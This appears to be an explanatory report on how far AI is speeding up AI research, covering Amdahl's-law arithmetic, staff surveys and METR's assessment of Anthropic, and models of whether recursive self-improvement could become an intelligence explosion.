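Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a steady growth of 35% a year. But the research effort behind this rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its effort about every ten years to keep up that pace. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing the R&D spending of the main chip firms by the wages of highly skilled workers. The increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold,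 depending on which spending they counted as chip research. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without a lasting rise in the growth rate.

A large, one-off addition of AI researchers should therefore speed a field up at first, but it would gradually slow again as ideas got harder to find. Whether better AI could keep adding researchers fast enough to prevent that slowdown is a separate question.

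### How many researchers AI could add

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

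10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. A day's research might take ten times more or fewer tokens than this, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more compute per token than today's systems. If it needed ten times as much, the 20 million AI researchers would fall to 2 million. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research. If the company kept 90% of it for customers, there would be 200,000 AI researchers instead of 2 million, which is still far more than any lab employs. The figure of half a million tokens is another weakness, because it measures what a model writes in a day-long attempt, whether or not the result is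 as good as an expert's.

Suppose a lab with 2,000 researchers adds 20 million more of equal skill. Its workforce becomes about 10,000 times larger, but its research probably won't go 10,000 times faster, because people working on the same problem duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. Economists often allow for this by raising the size of the workforce to a power below 1. With a power of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues tried as an alternative to their main assumption, 10,000 times as many researchers make research 1,000 times faster. With 0.4, which *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* treats as a severe penalty, they make it only 40 times faster.

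Nobody knows the right power for AI research. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three of its subfields and get 1.4, which would mean no penalty. But those estimates come from years when compute was also growing fast, so they may reflect gains that came from compute rather than researchers. Economists have also tested such formulas only on progress of a few per cent a year. A lab could avoid part of the penalty by running fewer copies at a higher speed, because one very fast researcher doesn't have to wait for others.

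### Six stages and a formula

AI may also be much better at some parts of research than at others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that researchers do at frontier labs and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 (not used) to 5 (working with little or no human involvement). It groups the tasks into six stages: deciding which idea to pursue, designing an experiment, building the code and datasets, running the experiment, analysing the results and communicating them to colleagues.

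Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 days stay as they were. The project now takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster (100 ÷ 28). In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. Even if AI did its 80% infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

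The same arithmetic works when AI helps more at some stages than at others. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Days before | AI's speed-up | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10 | None | 10 |
| Design | 10 | 2 times | 5 |
| Build | 40 | 10 times | 4 |
| Run | 20 | None | 20 |
| Analyse | 15 | 5 times | 3 |
| Communicate | 5 | 5 times | 1 |
| Whole project | 100 | 2.3 times | 43 |

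The share of time spent on deciding and running rises from 30% to 70%. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would save only 4 more days, whereas halving the length of the run would save 10. A lab could therefore report large gains in coding but see little further change in the pace of its research.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects something similar inside the company: the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote. That share may understate the agents' influence on planning, since a decision takes few words to record. AI can also help researchers decide which ideas to pursue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas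 would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that those not automated take as long as before. But people whose work AI has taken over can help with the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a fixed number of researchers who concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks as automation spreads. If the freed programmers cut the remaining 20 days of the project to 12, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 5 to 8.3. Whether they can help depends on the remaining work. Good programmers may be poor at choosing problems, and extra people can't speed up a training run.

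Automation also changes which tasks a project involves. When code takes little time to write, a team can test ideas that nobody would have spent a month on before. If it tests twenty ideas in the time it used to need for five, it will learn more, though probably less than four times as much, because it would have picked the five most promising ideas first. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing memos to summarise results for colleagues, if AI systems have other ways to share what they find. Other tasks will grow. People may spend more of their time checking that AI systems designed and ran their experiments correctly, and if this adds 5 days to the 28-day project, its speed-up falls from 3.6 to 3.

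Finally, some work can happen at the same time. If a team already writes up each experiment while the next one runs, automating the write-up saves no days. But a researcher who would have tried five designs in sequence, at 4 days each, could run all five at once and finish in 4 days instead of 20. This takes five times as much compute at a time, and the researcher can no longer use the first result to improve the second design.

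The formula therefore gives a first estimate, not a firm upper limit. It is most reliable over a few months, before a lab has had time to reorganise around the new tools.

### The weak-link argument

Economists make the same argument more generally. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly make up more of it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They apply this to research too, arguing that if some essential tasks still need people, the supply of people limits the flow of new ideas, however much computing power goes into the other tasks.

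Computers already do some mental work, such as huge calculations, almost instantly, but this hasn't transformed the pace of research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

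How much a weak link matters depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, research is like a recipe with fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra ideas to test. As σ approaches 1, plentiful work makes up for scarce work more and more easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much total output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

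gain = (1 / (1 − p))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In this formula, p is the tasks' share of total cost, not of time. The gain depends heavily on σ. For p = 80%, it is 2 if σ is 0.3, 5 if σ is 0.5 (the same as the limit from Amdahl's law), and 125 if σ is 0.75. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on how strongly hard-to-automate tasks would constrain AI research. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the US economy and put cognitive tasks at a third of GDP. With those values, infinite productivity at all cognitive tasks would raise GDP by less than 20%.

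Their historical evidence also suggests that automating more tasks matters more than speeding up those already automated. They estimate that if US private business had automated nothing new after 1950, it would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This figure is rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how quickly industries had automated their tasks. With σ at 0.1, the estimated loss drops to 57%.

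The main reply is that the last tasks may not stay bottlenecks for long. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea makes machines better at every task at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. In the 100-day project, a lab would stop trying to make coding faster and work on choosing experiments and running them more cheaply. Coey adds that AI could make people more productive at the tasks they keep, and that in software engineering it is becoming something like a digital worker. Earlier machines mostly did one job each, so somebody had to invent a new machine for the next job, which isn't necessary with a system that can learn new jobs.

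Growth forecasts depend heavily on when automation happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which bottlenecks don't prevent an intelligence explosion if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough, but the model shows only what could happen in principle. AI learns fastest when it can quickly find out whether it was right, as with code that either runs or crashes. A decision about which line of research to follow may take years to prove right or wrong, so making such decisions could be among the last tasks to be automated. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests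 frontier models, lists several possible bottlenecks but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

### Why the last 5% matters so much

The table applies Amdahl's law to different shares of automated work.

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
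| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI is ten times faster than people, raising the share of research tasks it does from 50% to 95% adds more speed than raising it from 95% to 100%. If AI is 100 times faster, the first increase raises the overall speed-up from 2 times to 17 times, and the second raises it from 17 times to 100 times. The last few tasks therefore matter most when AI is extremely fast at everything else.

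AI can raise this limit by doing the remaining tasks faster, even if it does them no better than people. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* describes a hypothetical AI that is superhuman at 190 research activities but gives little help with ten others. If those ten make up 1% of the workload, research can go at most 100 times faster. If AI did them no better than a person but 30 times faster, the limit would rise to 3,000 times.

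Full automation would also change what sets the pace in the long run. A lab that has automated 95% of its tasks still needs people for the rest and can't copy them, while a fully automated lab could add researchers by adding compute. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95% raises output about 3.6 times (with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3). Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. When they base the model on historical data on US business, the two scenarios look almost identical for the next 75 years, so modest early acceleration is poor evidence of which one is coming.

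Because of Amdahl's law, it matters whether a definition of AGI requires "most" tasks or "all" of them. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter by outperforming people at most economically valuable work and still leave them 20% of research, in which case it would speed research up at most fivefold. Anyone who expects AGI to make research 100 times faster needs a definition under which AI does at least 99% of the work, which is much closer to Hassabis's "all the cognitive capabilities".

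Even Hassabis's definition covers only what a mind can do, and part of the "run" stage is waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. If this waiting takes up 20% of a project, an AI with every human ability could also speed it up at most fivefold, unless it found a way to learn the same things from shorter runs. An AI that could do all six stages of AI research but couldn't draft a contract or diagnose a patient would meet few definitions of AGI, yet it could speed up AI research as much as one that met them all.

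## How to measure what AI does for AI research now

To use the formula for partial automation, you need to know what share of research time AI can speed up and how much faster AI does that work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures from counting code, polling staff, tracking how much work people hand over to AI and testing its judgement, but these figures don't measure either quantity directly. In November 2026 METR added an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models.

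### Counts of activity

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

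OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates as 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The total includes agents started by other agents, and eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours of successful work. The figure does show how quickly use has grown, since the agents' total was still below the human staff's before June. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had much more compute than in 2025, so AI may not be the main reason.

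A count of activity can still support a rough estimate of output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, asked what eight times as much code would do for everything an Anthropic researcher produces. The simplest version assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else:

gain in output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is coding's share of the time. The gain in output hardly changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If σ is 0.5, researchers would shift much of their time from coding to other work, so they would have to code 23 times faster per hour to produce eight times the code. Output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If σ is 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times faster at it. Output would rise by a factor of 2.91.

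The eightfold increase is the weak point. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as much code for the same task, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and the gain in output falls to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they barely need, such as a web page for monitoring their agents. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times.

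### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. An earlier Anthropic staff survey found a self-reported gain of 50%. The company thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

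It is also unclear what "four times" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates several meanings:

- Serial labour acceleration: how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does with AI.
- Parallel labour acceleration: how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, to do as well.
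- Current work acceleration: how many times longer the past week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of the work that AI does.

Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, but would not otherwise have built it. This is a tenfold gain by the third measure, but may be almost nothing by the first. The difference matters at Anthropic, where 27% of Claude-assisted work in the earlier survey was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration with Mythos Preview was about 1.55.

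People can also misjudge their own speed. METR's 2025 trial gave experienced open-source developers a set of tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had, by about 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show whether AI speeds up programmers now. It is still good evidence about self-reports, because the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold, but the error may differ for other people using better tools.

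METR started a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some of them, and some of their tasks, were missing from the experiment. METR (2026) concluded that its measured speed-up was unreliable because the speed-up could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks. Surveys are easier to run, and Kwa recounts that participants in one by METR reported a gain of around two times, but this is again a self-report.

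METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026 and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. Individual gains also don't add up to the same gain for a company. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become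 a bottleneck.

### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where no person is involved.

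This index is better evidence than a count of code because it covers the whole research process and takes account of who directs the work. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the work Claude leads used to fill 26% of research time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times faster (1 / 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

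Autonomy is only useful if the work succeeds. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the work, and Anthropic warns that success rates can also shift with the mix of tasks.

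OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so an agent that needed several corrections could still qualify. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI says this researcher will work "under human supervision", though Altman and Pachocki had earlier spoken of a fully autonomous one. An intern needs somebody to define the task, and the harder part of the 2028 goal is probably deciding which tasks are worth doing.

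### Tests of research judgement

Claude is already very good at reaching goals set by someone else. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these speed-ups don't carry over to real training runs.

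In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves.

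The agents spent about ten times as many hours on the problem as two people working 40-hour weeks, who would have spent about 80. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can search for a solution when it can check its own score, but most research decisions have no such score.

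Anthropic has also tested smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This sample favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better roughly 42% of the time.

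These tests don't measure how well Claude chooses which problems to work on, which Anthropic says is one of the things people still do better. The company argues that this advantage matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is now good at that. It gives no figure for how much of its own progress comes from such work rather than from choosing the right problem.

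### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these measures track the inputs to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* measures output instead, by comparing how quickly Anthropic's models have improved in different periods. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

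METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in a document published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use.

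A faster rise in scores doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

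METR says its estimate could be too high, because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, if the index normally rises 12 points a year but rose only 10 a year in that period, a rise of 19 points would be 1.9 times the earlier rate but only 1.6 times the normal one. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much the models' real-world effects grew. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

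Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

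The assessment is still the best evidence available, because METR doesn't accept payment for its work and its conclusion was less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR judged that the public version of that month's risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If only the part due to AI counts, the 1.8 figure is just below the threshold, but the uncertainty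 is far too wide to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### From faster labour to faster progress

If AI makes researchers four times faster, AI progress won't go four times faster, because it also depends on compute. Greenblatt estimates the effect in two steps. The first combines labour and the compute available for experiments:

speed of AI research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

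With the same compute, researchers who work four times faster make research about 2.1 times faster. In the second step, Greenblatt assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times faster (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3). To double the original pace of progress, researchers would have to work 5.3 times faster.

Kwa uses the same exponents but gets 3.5 for a doubling, because Kwa leaves out the second step and measures only research speed. The exponents are also guesses, and Greenblatt considers both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling overall progress requires labour to be 3.7 times faster with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times faster with 0.3.

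As Greenblatt understands it, a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires labour to be about eight times faster for progress to double. Anthropic seemed to set the bar much higher when it released Mythos Preview. It wrote that doubling progress would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, which suggests that a 40-fold gain is needed. Greenblatt is very sceptical. His formula implies that labour 40 times faster would make progress 5.4 times faster, though he trusts it only for increases below about 30-fold. More charitably, Anthropic may not have taken the fourfold answer literally, and 40 would then be a staff survey response rather than a measure of how much faster labour is.

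The formula for partial automation makes the three estimates easier to compare. In the formula, p is the share of progress that depends on labour and s is the factor by which labour speeds up. If the overall speed-up is 2, then p = 0.5 / (1 − 1/s).

| Estimate | Faster labour needed to double progress | Labour share this implies | Limit if labour became infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5 times | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
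| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands it | 8 times | 0.57 | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | 40 times | 0.51 | 2.05 times |

The labour needed differs eightfold, while the labour share differs by only 0.12. At a share of 0.5, no amount of faster labour could more than double progress, so small disagreements near that point change the answer greatly. The limits in the last column come from the partial-automation formula. In Greenblatt's own formula, extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, so there is no limit.

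METR's estimate doesn't settle the dispute. If Anthropic's staff really worked 12 times faster, the three labour shares would imply progress 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 times faster, and Greenblatt's formula would imply 2.9. All four results lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Choosing between them would require a measure of the staff's speedup that doesn't rely on their own impressions. The obvious way to get one is a randomised trial, which needs researchers willing to do half their tasks without AI.

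## How to judge whether AI progress would keep accelerating

If AI has doubled the pace of a lab's research, the pace could stay there, fall back as ideas get harder to find, or keep rising because each better AI speeds up the next round of research. A lab can become much faster without continuing to accelerate, but Good's "intelligence explosion" requires the pace to keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the lab adds no people, chips or other outside inputs.

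### How long each turn of the loop takes

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Older technologies have similar loops. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, but people still do much of the work needed to get from one improvement to the next. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it is taking over a growing share of these tasks, so each improvement speeds up more of the work on the next one.

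The time one turn of the loop takes depends on whether it runs through software, chip design or chip production. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time". It can be seconds when an agent rewrites its own harness, months when AI improves the way a lab trains its next model, and decades when the improvement is a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Better chip designs for existing factories fall in between, because somebody still has to manufacture and install the chips. Better AI also earns a lab more revenue to spend on chips and data, which creates another loop.

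The fastest loops aren't the most powerful. For example, an agent that kept redesigning its harness but not the model inside it would probably soon run out of improvements. Most of the debate is therefore about improving software as a whole, including training methods, while the number of chips stays fixed.

### The model and the number r

Chan and colleagues describe this software loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

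dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, such as how much research a lab's AI can do on a given set of chips.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff to extra labour. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

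While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

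Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements make training more efficient. Progress would be ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

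With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, r is 0.7. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so the next doubling takes 23% longer. The table compares the two cases with one in which r is exactly 1.

| Months taken by | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

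In all three cases the software ends up 512 times better. With r at 0.7, this takes almost nine years, and progress never stops, but it would not count as an explosion.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it does so. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the one before, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

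In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that A becomes infinite in the equation after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Since A can't actually become infinite, something outside the equation must limit A's growth before then.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could well be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

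These estimates may be too high because compute was growing fast in the years they cover, and some improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a lab trains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones otherwise. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore get less from the same research. The λ of 1.40 also looks suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, despite any duplicated work. In Ord's version of the equation, λ can't exceed 1.

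The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out gains from later stages of training and from better harnesses. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones, although one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Other problems could make the estimates of r either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Their data also cover how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently models run.

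Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, deals with part of this by using separate versions of r for efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains let a lab do more of the research that AI can already do, while capability gains let AI do tasks it couldn't do before. An explosion requires both versions of r to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

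Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but that figure reflects uncertainty about the inputs more than it forecasts the outcome. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ about tenfold. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

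### Diminishing returns

The model already uses β to account for ideas getting harder to find, so an r above 1 means that the growing AI workforce more than makes up for this. But the philosopher David Thorstad is among those who doubt that r would stay above 1 for long. *From AGI to ASI* cites his work when it calls sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, "a strong assumption". Growth in natural systems usually starts fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve.

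Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits. The effect on the pace of progress depends on how much the software improves before then. If r starts at 1.39 and drops to 1 after three doublings, progress settles at 2.25 times its original pace, which a lab's competitors might barely notice. If the drop comes after nine doublings, progress settles at more than 11 times the original pace. Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. Ord points out that an explosion could end well short of the limits of intelligence, for example at the limits of neural networks or of the information in their training data.

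### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on the final training of its models. If AI supplied a thousand times as many ideas but compute stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but whether a lab can then run more experiments depends on how large they have to be. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run, and then doubles the efficiency of its software. If the experiments can stay the same size, it can now run 200. But the doubling also makes the largest training run twice as big in effect, so if experiments must stay at 1% of that size to be informative,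 the lab can still run only 100.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to try to measure how well each can replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

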